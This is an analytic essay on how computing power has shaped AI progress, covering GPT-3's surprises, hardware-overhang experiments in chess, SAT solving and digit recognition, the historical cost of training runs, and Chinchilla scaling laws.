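GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the largest version, saying that people might misuse it. In 2020, Gwern recalled in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-2 "surprised everyone". OpenAI's choice of data is better evidence of surprise than this later recollection. The company had filtered the training text to keep only English because it doubted that the model had room for more. About 10 megabytes of French slipped through, and GPT-2 could still translate a little between the two languages.

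GPT-2 did poorly on standard tests. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that GPT-2 answered only 4% of one set of factual questions correctly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, using V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which agrees with Gwern's figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

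Models before GPT-3 usually needed further training on thousands of examples of each task. With GPT-3, a user could instead write between 10 and 100 worked examples in the input, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this few-shot learning. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* describes this behaviour as "mostly absent" in GPT-2.

Given worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters got about half of the two-digit additions right and fewer than a tenth of the three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, so it was probably calculating rather than repeating memorized answers.

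GPT-3's loss fell close to a curve that OpenAI had fitted to smaller models, but its abilities were more surprising. In April 2020, a month before the GPT-3 paper, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that successful communication depends on shared experience of the world, which text alone does not provide. Brown and colleagues quote them in the GPT-3 paper as saying that making hardware and data larger by orders of magnitude is "not the path forward". One reason was slow progress on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. Doubling the size of the largest models had recently raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points, to 68%.

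GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the previous record holder, which had 17 billion parameters. That is 3.4 doublings, so at the earlier rate of 1.5 points per doubling, GPT-3 should have scored about 73%. It scored 76% without examples and 86% with them.

Without examples, GPT-3 beat the forecast by only three points. Most of the improvement came with the examples, and some of that had little to do with size, because a version with 2.7 billion parameters also beat the old record holder when given examples. Some LAMBADA passages were also in the training data, though Brown and colleagues found that this made almost no difference. The result is evidence against the view that scaling had nearly stopped helping on this test, but it doesn't settle Bisk and colleagues' main claim, that understanding language requires experience of the world.

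Reactions to GPT-3 were slow and uneven. Gwern complained in 2020 that researchers had shown remarkably little interest in its announcement. Researchers met later that year to discuss such models, and *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that they found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Gwern had expected the gains to fade at around 100 billion parameters, but published that expectation only after seeing GPT-3, so it doesn't count as evidence of surprise.

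### How modest the machines were

The table compares the four systems by each measure of modesty. The comparison with later machines uses Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP).

| System | Training compute | Compared with Grok 4 | Compared with others' work on the task | Compared with what society could afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN | 10¹⁰ FLOP | 50 million billion times less | Similar: a rival group used the same kind of computer | Tiny |
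| TD-Gammon | 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP | 30 trillion times less | Large: over a month of training | Tiny |
| AlexNet (one network) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | A billion times less | Large network, but on cheap cards | Tiny |
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,600 times less | Ten times the size of the previous record holder | Small |

All four systems ran on modest hardware by later standards, but three were ambitious when they were new. Tesauro wrote in 1995 that training TD-Gammon used "massive computing power". Krizhevsky and colleagues called AlexNet one of the largest networks of its type to date, and said that its size was limited mainly by memory and patience. GPT-3 was the largest neural network anyone had trained at the time, and very few research groups could have paid for it.

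All four systems were cheap compared with what society could have afforded, including GPT-3 at about $5 million. In a simulation by Epoch AI, 16 million GTX 580 cards, the kind used to train AlexNet, could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, about 200 million times AlexNet's total. The cards would have cost around $5 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Some of the simulation's inputs are guesses, such as the delays in passing data between cards.

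Even if the simulation is right, nobody in 2012 knew how to turn that much compute into a useful model. The transformer design that GPT-3 uses did not appear until 2017. So the large gap between what researchers spent and what society could have afforded shows that spending could have grown, but it doesn't show that money was all researchers lacked.

### Promises that failed and attempts nobody remembers

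The perceptron is the best-known example of a system that did less than people expected. In July 1958 the US Navy and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed reporters a simple neural network running on a $2 million IBM 704 computer. After 50 tries, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. According to *The New York Times*, the Navy expected the program to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A first version that could read and write was due in about a year, at a cost of $100,000. Later versions were supposed to recognise people and instantly translate speech.

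Rosenblatt's group built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple shapes and letters but fell far short of these promises. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot learn certain basic distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

The Navy had reasoned that because a small machine had shown some ability to learn, bigger ones would do far more. People who expect surprises from larger machines today reason in much the same way. Computers can now recognise faces and translate speech, using many-layered descendants of the perceptron, and supporters can count this as a success because the argument has no deadline. But it took about half a century and new training methods, and anyone who had planned around the 1958 forecast would have been badly misled.

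People also remember the successes. If a decade produces five famous surprises, they could have come from 10 ambitious attempts, a success rate of 50%, or from 500, a rate of 1%. Nobody has a full count of the failures, so nobody can tell from the famous cases how often small machines exceed expectations.

Tesauro described some of the failures that this list leaves out. In 1995 he wrote that reinforcement learning had produced few practical successes on large problems despite years of attention. Self-play had also gone wrong in checkers and Go, where a program can get stuck in a narrow set of positions and learn a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Backgammon avoids this because the dice keep producing new positions. The dice also help ensure that even games played at random eventually end. Tesauro guessed that TD-Gammon's approach would be harder to apply to chess and Go.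 AlphaGo Zero did learn Go by self-play in 2017, but it used a far deeper network, extensive search and about ten billion times TD-Gammon's compute.

The same bias affects how people remember a single system. GPT-3's arithmetic became famous, but the model scored 49% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing would give 50%. It also could not reverse the letters of a word.

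The claim that early systems surprised people on small machines holds only in a weaker form. All four systems used little compute by today's standards, but only GPT-3 clearly beat a published expectation about AI, and it did so by a small margin unless it had examples to follow. Judging by the state of their fields, TD-Gammon and AlexNet were probably surprises too, but ALVINN is not documented as one. GPT-3, the best-documented surprise, was also the largest of the four relative to its time, so these cases are better evidence that unusually large machines produce surprises than that small ones do. However, all four were chosen because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often either happens.

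## What newer programs can do on older machines

Researchers can test whether better programs would have let old computers do far more. They run new software at the speed of an old machine, or old software on a new machine, and compare the results with what people achieved at the time. This tests a weaker version of McCarthy's claim that the machines of the 1970s were fast enough for human-level AI, which nobody can test.

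### Chess at the speed of a 1994 desktop

Chess suits such experiments because programs from several decades are still available and the Elo scale rates them all by their results. If one player is rated d points above another, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player with a 200-point lead should average about 0.76 points per game.

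Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, was an IBM supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how fast a computer running modern software would have to be to match it. He used Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016 with no neural network, and slowed it down by limiting how many positions it could examine in a game. The slowed program played about 10,000 simulated games against even slower versions of itself and against older programs with known ratings. He used old benchmarks to convert each limit into a processor speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), with an error of perhaps 20%.

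At the full speed of a 2019 computer, Stockfish 8 has a rating of about 3,400. At 68 MIPS it reaches 2,850, which was about Kasparov's level. The 100 MHz version of Intel's 486 processor, introduced in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. An ordinary desktop running Stockfish 8 could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

Hippke estimates that the hardware overhang in chess is at most two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The overhang is smaller on the slow 386 computers of the late 1980s, because no program can do much with so few instructions. He guesses that even future programs will not increase it beyond three orders of magnitude.

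The experiment simulated a 486 rather than running Stockfish on a real one. The simulation kept memory constant, although few computers of that era had as much as Stockfish normally uses. This probably matters little, since memory size changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. A more serious limitation is that developers of modern chess programs learned what works by having computers play huge numbers of games. The experiment shows that a 1994 desktop could have run a program of Kasparov's strength, but people in 1994 could not have developed the program on that desktop.

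Programs based on neural networks do worse on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself, reaches a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8, which doesn't use a neural network, plays as well with about half the compute. On older machines, a large network may not fit in memory at all.

Go gives a different result. A reader of a later chess discussion pointed out that KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core even when it hardly searches ahead. The reader added that older Go programs could not reach that level even on large computing clusters. But KataGo's network had learned from an enormous number of games, and the reader thought it implausible that anyone could have trained such a network on 20-year-old hardware.

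### Old chess programs on new machines

The reverse experiment matters because designers fit their programs to the computers they have. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) divides progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate their effects.

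He proposed first slowing the new program until it only just beat the old one on the old one's usual hardware. The compute saved would measure how much software had improved at the job the old program was built for. The next step would be to speed up the old program until it matched the new one on modern hardware. The speedup needed would also include the gain from adaptation. Suppose the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Software has then improved 100-fold at the old job, and the other factor of 100 comes from adaptation.

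Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tested Rebel 6, a strong chess program of the 1990s, on new hardware. It lost all 1,000 fast games against a current version of Stockfish. By the Elo formula, this result suggests a gap of at least about 1,000 points but sets no upper limit, so he could not estimate how much more compute Rebel needed to match Stockfish.

He got a usable number by comparing two programs closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became only eight times faster. Software therefore contributed the equivalent of five doublings of compute, and hardware contributed three.

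Hippke attributes 30 to 50% of the improvement in ratings to faster hardware, which is too high. He divides the 189 points that the older version gained from faster hardware by the rating gap between the two versions, which is 379 or 631 points depending on the rating list. But those lists compare the versions on equal hardware, so the gap includes only the software's contribution. Dividing the 189 points by the sum of both contributions puts hardware's share at 23 to 33%.

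Even this figure may overstate how much software contributed. Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions. The measurement counts that network as better software, although training it took modern hardware. Hippke also tested only fast games, with 30 seconds or less per side.

Christiano later used measurements of Stockfish 8, which has no neural network and so avoids that problem. He estimated that modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Hardware improved far more. Stockfish 8 examines about 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 71 million on a leading desktop processor from 2021, more than 11,000 times as many.

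Hardware progress therefore mattered much more than software progress for reaching the standard of 1995, but software matters more for reaching today's standard because extra speed brings diminishing gains. On a very slow machine, doubling Stockfish's compute adds about 300 rating points. After ten doublings, the next adds only about 30. An old program could hardly reach a modern rating on any affordable machine.

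Chess may also be a poor guide to the rest of AI. One reader objected that Christiano had picked it for its long, steady record, and that this way of choosing favours fields where progress came from many small tricks. In other fields, a single idea has made a previously impossible task easy, or faster machines have brought nearly all the improvement.

### Logic problems on a 1999 computer

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran new SAT solvers on old computers and old solvers on new ones. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for true and false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. The formula "(A or B) and not A" has a solution, with A false and B true, but "A and not A" has none. Real problems can have a vast number of possible combinations of values.

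One team consisted of three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. The other had three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved, including results for the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one.

| Average solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
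|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. The two teams of programs tie at 124 problems if a problem counts as solved when any program on the team solves it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

New hardware alone added 27 problems, and new software alone added 41. Using both added 138, so about half of the improvement appeared only when both were new and cannot be credited to either hardware or software alone.

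Twenty years of hardware progress did almost nothing for some older methods until somebody had an idea that could use it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers based on methods from different periods. His version of a method from the early 1960s solved six problems on the 1999 computer and four on the 2019 one. When a second program simplified the problems first, the same solver went from four to 45. His version of a later method, which learns a new rule from every dead end it reaches, went from 31 to 98.

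The experiment also showed signs of the adaptation Christiano described. MapleSat, which won the 2019 solver competition, solved the most problems on the new computer (195), but on the old one it solved the fewest of the three modern solvers (77). Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware was part of the reason.

The choice of problems probably favoured the newer solvers. The problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, after all three older solvers were written. The researchers also used one of the new solvers, Glucose, to help choose among the available collections, and it then did best on the old computer.

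### A 1989 network with modern methods

Stockfish 8 and the SAT solvers follow procedures that people wrote, but most of today's AI learns from data. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters, and training it on 7,291 small images took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022 and repeated its training on his laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original run. The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His copy misclassified 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original network on its own test set.

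He then added methods that researchers had developed in the meantime, but kept the same 7,291 images and a network of about the same size. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the network | Passes through the images | Mistakes out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Outputs treated as probabilities | 23 | 87 |
| A newer method of adjusting the parameters | 23 | 72 |
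| Images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Some units switched off at random during training | 80 | 32 |

Together the changes removed about 60% of the mistakes. Shifting the images slightly helped the most. It gives the network more varied examples without anyone having to collect them. Dropout, which switches off units at random, stops the network from relying too heavily on any one of them.

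Eighty passes through the training data would have taken the 1989 workstation a little over ten days, compared with three days for the original 23 passes. LeCun's group could have run the longer training, so a lack of ideas was limiting their accuracy. The true reduction in errors may be somewhat smaller than 60%, because Karpathy checked every change against the same test images and kept the changes that helped.

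More data also helped. When trained on 50,000 images, the copy made 54 mistakes with the original methods and 24 when the modern methods were added. But the run with the original methods went through the larger collection 100 times. That is about 30 times as much training, and it would have taken the 1989 workstation three months.

Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. A small transformer did worse than the old design, and several other modern techniques help mainly in much larger networks. He concluded that if he had gone back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. Today's image networks have about a million times as many parameters as the 1989 one.

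The 1989 workstation therefore had some unused potential, but better methods only made it better at reading digits. To support the argument for further surprises, they would have had to give it a new kind of ability.

### Running a model and training one

Hobbyists have shown that very old computers can run small language models. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a test on a Pentium II computer that the company bought on eBay for £118.88. The computer had 128 megabytes of memory. The test used a short program by Karpathy that runs models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2.

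Yeo (2025) adapted the same program to DOS, an even older operating system, and tried it on a range of machines. These tests used small models that Karpathy had already trained on a collection of simple stories.

| Computer | Parameters | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz (1990s) | 260,000 | 2.08 | Yeo |
| Pentium laptop, 200 MHz (1996) | 15 million | 0.43 | Yeo |
| Pentium II with Windows 98 | 260,000 | 39.31 | EXO Labs |
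| Pentium II with Windows 98 | 15 million | 1.03 | EXO Labs |
| Pentium M laptop, 1.7 GHz (2004) | 110 million | 1.71 | Yeo |

EXO Labs also estimates that a Llama model with a billion parameters would produce 0.0093 tokens per second on the Pentium II, or one token every 108 seconds. The company had not yet run the whole model, which is too large for the computer's memory.

Training a model is much harder than running it, because training takes about three times as much calculation per token and has to cover a huge number of tokens. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, or 300 million tokens for the 15-million-parameter model. The Pentium II ran that model at 1.03 tokens per second, so training it at a third of that speed would take about 28 years. Software that processed many tokens at once might be several times faster, but training would still take years.

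By the same rule, the Pentium II could train the 260,000-parameter model in under five days. A home computer in the late 1990s was therefore fast enough, at least in arithmetic, to train a very small language model. Nobody made one of this kind, because the transformer did not exist yet.

Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes how a programmer named Damien trained a tiny transformer on a PDP-11, a 1970s design and a smaller relative of the computer that Moravec and McCarthy argued about. The program had to fit into 32 kilobytes of memory, so he replaced slow calculations with tables of precomputed answers and used integers instead of floating-point numbers. After 350 training steps, which took about five minutes, the model made no mistakes.

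The transformer's only task was to reverse a list of digits, which an ordinary program can do in a line or two. Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11* reports a demonstration of a similar model on an original PDP-11 with a 6 MHz processor. These projects show that the transformer architecture doesn't require modern chips. But they provide little evidence about whether a useful transformer could have run on such a machine, and even less about whether one could have been trained on it.

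### What a modern training run would have cost

Another way to compare a modern model with past hardware is by cost. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a May 2026 post by the research group MIT FutureTech, estimates the price of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in three different years. Shannon founded information theory. The estimates ignore the cost of data and assume that the modern algorithms were already known.

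| Hardware | Speed in FLOP per second | What the price includes | Cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 | Construction and nine years of electricity | $9 billion trillion |
| Titan supercomputer, 2012 | 6.75 × 10¹⁵ (25% of its peak) | Construction, an upgrade and seven years of electricity | $12 billion |
| Nvidia H100 chips, 2026 | 4 × 10¹⁴ each (40% of their peak) | Rent of $1.50 per chip per hour | $105 million |

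ENIAC, an early electronic computer built for the US Army, cost $487,000. It used 150 kilowatts, so nine years of electricity at two cents per kilowatt-hour would have added about $237,000. The total is about $12.3 million in 2026 dollars. The machine could have done at most 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP in those nine years, which makes the price about $0.000086 per FLOP. At that price, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost nearly $9 billion trillion, about 70 million times the world's yearly economic output.

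From ENIAC to Titan, the cost fell about 750 billion-fold. MIT FutureTech gives the fall as 719 trillion-fold, about a thousand times more than its own totals imply. From Titan to 2026, the cost fell another 114-fold. The pace hardly changed, with the cost falling by a factor of about 1.5 a year in the first period and 1.4 a year in the second. The post contrasts enormous efficiency gains before 2012 with "minimal" ones since, but that compares 66 years with 14.

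The comparison with investment has another problem. MIT FutureTech assumes that investment in compute grew by a factor of 1.5 a year until 2012 and 4.3 a year after that, but these are the rates Sevilla and colleagues found for training compute, which already include the effect of cheaper hardware. Without that effect, spending per training run was almost flat before 2012 and has grown about threefold a year since. This supports the post's main historical point, that cheaper hardware accounts for nearly all the early growth in compute.

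The $12 billion figure for Titan covers only the project's share of each machine's seven-year life. A single Titan would have needed about 470 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP, so finishing in three months would have taken around 1,900 of them. Building them would have cost about $185 billion, and other users would have had to pay for the machines' remaining years.

Epoch AI's simulation of the same task on AlexNet's graphics cards does count the full purchase price, about $5 billion for the cards alone. It splits the training examples among 1,024 groups of cards, divides the network's layers into 32 stages within each group, and spreads the arithmetic of each stage over 512 cards. The chips for GPT-4, by comparison, cost around $400 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would already have been possible in 2012, but only for a government or one of the largest companies.

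### Whether compute or ideas set the limit

MIT FutureTech uses these costs to argue that researchers had the ideas for modern AI long before they had the compute. In 1948 Shannon described how to predict the next piece of an English text from the words before it, and how to measure the quality of the predictions. Rosenblatt invented the perceptron in 1957 and was discussing multilayer networks by 1962. Several people discovered early versions of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how to adjust each parameter, before it became widely used in the mid-1980s.

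In a 1990 review of 30 years of work on neural networks, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow computers kept the networks small.

There is a strong case that computing was too expensive in the early decades to train a modern model. If prices fell steadily between 1946 and 2012, then until around 1990 a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost more than the world now produces in a year. Even a complete description of a modern model would not have helped Shannon unless somebody also found a way to train it with far less compute.

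In 2012, more spending would probably not have produced a model that could hold a conversation. Enough hardware was on sale, but nobody had yet invented the transformer. The extra money would have paid for a larger AlexNet, which might have been very good at recognising images.

MIT FutureTech accepts that some important algorithms were missing but argues that more compute would have brought them sooner, because it would have shown which ideas worked and attracted more people to the field. Karpathy's experiment gives some support to both sides. Several modern techniques help only in large networks, so researchers with small machines had little reason to look for them. But shifting an image by one pixel helped even on the 1989 network, and anyone with a Sun workstation and a free week could have tried it.

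Another objection is that the first system to do something often uses far more compute than the task needs. Smerity, in *The compute and data moats are dead*, gives the example of a network that used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to learn to recognise cats. A year later, three servers with four graphics cards each were enough. An automatic search for good network designs took at least 32,400 hours of graphics-card time, and little more than a year later it took less than 16.

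Smerity, who worked on language models, had believed that only huge amounts of compute could match the results of that search, and had used up to 40 graphics cards trying. While tidying up some teaching code, Smerity found a simple change that beat all earlier results in a few hours on one card.

These cases show that estimates based on the first successful run, like the 10²⁶ FLOP in the cost comparison, can greatly overstate the compute a task requires. The cases also fit Moravec's advice to start with raw power and refine the design later. Smerity also compares extra compute to adding engines to a plane, and accepts that very large experiments often provide the insights behind later methods that need less compute. To the extent that they do, running a newer program on an old machine exaggerates what people could have achieved with that machine at the time, because they would have had to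 discover the program without the larger computers that helped others find it.

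## How more computing allows larger models and datasets

The most direct way to use more compute is to train a larger model on more data. For a language model, a simple formula connects the three quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The estimate for GPT-3 likewise uses 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer can train a model with 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, or one with a trillion parameters on 170 billion tokens. The formula doesn't show which is better. A small model has too few parameters to capture the patterns in the text, while a large one may have too little training data to set all its parameters well.

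### Dividing compute between size and data

Until 2022, developers used most of their extra compute to make models larger. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3, but both models were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

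Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine levels of compute and looked for the size with the lowest loss. With this method and two others, the best numbers of parameters and training tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so a developer who doubles one should double the other.

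Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as many tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best system of June 2023 to score 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that mark more than a year early. The improvement over Gopher came from dividing the same compute better between model size and data, though finding the right division took hundreds of smaller training runs.

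Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of only one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher.

The ratio stays nearly the same at every scale because size and data have similar effects on loss. Hoffmann and colleagues describe loss by the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which the second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio from this formula. If both exponents are 0.35, loss is lowest for a given amount of compute when the two terms are equal. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is then (B/A)^(1/0.35), whatever the amount of compute, and it comes to 20 if B is 2.85 times A.

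Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore suits a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. At 0.8 English words per token, that is nearly 15 trillion words, or about 150 million books of 100,000 words each. With 100 times as much compute, the model and dataset both grow tenfold, to 9 trillion parameters and 180 trillion tokens.

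Developers often depart from the rule on purpose. Models with more parameters cost more to run, so a smaller model trained on more text can be cheaper overall. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, calculate that Meta's Llama 3 70B used about ten times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends. At that ratio, 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough to train a model with 0.29 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens, about three times as much text as the rule recommends for the same amount of computing.

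### How loss falls

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the Chinchilla data points from a graph and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The 1.82 is the irreducible loss, the uncertainty that even a perfect model would have, because a writer can continue most sentences in more than one way. The other two terms are the reducible loss. Loss also depends on the test text and on how a program splits it into tokens, so the losses below 1 that OpenAI has published don't contradict this formula.

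The table applies the formula to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. All the models except the first are larger than those used to fit the formula.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 9 billion | 180 billion | 0.32 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.14 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 0.06 | 1.88 |
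| 10²⁸ FLOP | 9 trillion | 180 trillion | 0.03 | 1.84 |

Each row has 100 times the compute of the row above. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.18, the next by 0.08 and the last by 0.04. The diminishing returns that sceptics of scaling point to are in prediction, and a small improvement in prediction can come with a new ability, as happened with GPT-3's arithmetic.

When a developer chooses the best model size and dataset, the two shrinking terms combine into one power law. Reducible loss is then proportional to 1/C^γ, where C is compute and γ = αβ/(α + β), so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute. Published values of γ differ widely. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which implies that each halving takes about 1,700 times the compute. The original Chinchilla formula gives 0.154,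 or about 90 times.

### Why published exponents differ

Some of the difference comes from the text and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues point out that another group using the same tokenizer on slightly different text found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, close to their own. Hoffmann and colleagues used a different tokenizer and different text. The models also differed in size, and those of Gundlach and colleagues had at most 29 million parameters, so applying their exponent to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP means extrapolating over about nine orders of magnitude.

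Fitting mistakes also matter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the software Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit their formula had stopped before it reached the best fit. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 they had used for Chinchilla. The corrected formula implies about 20, and its two exponents combine to about 0.178.

Some exponents also describe total loss, including the part that cannot be reduced. The formula that Gwern used to forecast GPT-3's successors, for example, has an exponent of 0.048 and no separate term for irreducible loss. Total loss levels off as it approaches its floor, which makes the exponent look smaller. Taken literally, the formula implies that halving total loss would take nearly two million times the compute, and that loss could keep falling toward zero.

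Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the true exponent is one-sixth, or 0.167, for all current language models. In their account, loss has three reducible parts:

- The first comes from unfinished training and falls as the cube root of training time. The cause is softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, because its corrections become weaker as the predictions become more confident.
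- The second is inversely proportional to the model's width. A model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with each other.
- The last is inversely proportional to the number of layers, because the layers do similar work and their errors average out.

Together, these relationships make reducible loss fall as the cube root of both model size and dataset size, and as the sixth root of compute. Liu and Gore found that the formula fits three families of models well, but they call it a hypothesis that needs more testing.

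The table compares the four exponents for reducible loss. The last column assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Source | Exponent | Compute needed to halve reducible loss | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 1,700× | 4.6 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 90× | 2.8 |
| Liu and Gore | 0.167 | 64× | 2.6 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 49× | 2.4 |

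If Liu and Gore are right, better data and designs can lower the whole curve but can't make it steeper. Cutting the reducible loss by a tenth at every level of compute would help as much as using 1.9 times the compute, but each further halving of that loss would still take 64 times the compute.

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) argues the opposite, that the exponent depends on the data. A few patterns in language are very common and a huge number are rare, and a model learns the common ones first. How quickly loss falls then depends on how quickly the patterns become rarer. In tests with different distributions of patterns, loss fell at the rates this theory predicts. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) likewise cites evidence that a new kind of data or a new training method can change both the slope and the floor. If so, a developer could get more from each tenfold increase in compute by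 changing the training data.

### Making data with compute

Compute can also help produce training data. Programs can turn scanned books and recorded speech into text, using inference compute for each page or minute of audio.

Filtering data also takes compute. A developer can train a small classifier to recognise useful text and then run it over everything collected from the web. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so a classifier with 100 million parameters could read 100 trillion tokens for 2 × 10²² FLOP, only one five-thousandth of the compute used in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

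Good filters also make more text usable. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated text. Villalobos and colleagues raised the estimate fivefold because of this finding.

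Models can also write training text themselves. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, studied rewrites, in which a model turns a web page into a tutorial, a table, a list of questions and answers, or a mathematical explanation. The rewriting model has to read the page and write a new version, which takes about four FLOP per parameter for each token of the result. With N_r for the rewriter's parameters and R for the share of training tokens that are rewrites, the total cost is

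C = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_r × R × D

The rewriter in the main experiment had 1.7 billion parameters, so each rewritten token took 6.8 billion FLOP. Training a model with 300 million parameters on that token takes 1.8 billion FLOP, so rewriting would take almost four times as much computation as training. For a model with 22 billion parameters, rewriting would add only about 5% to the training computation.

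The best share of synthetic text in training data rises with the amount of computing used. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. Roberts and colleagues predicted the 32% figure from runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They then trained four models at 10²² FLOP with different shares, and the model with 32% did best.

That model also predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 collections, with a tenth of the training compute. The rewriter was slightly better on average. A model can therefore learn from synthetic text without being limited to the abilities of the model that wrote it.

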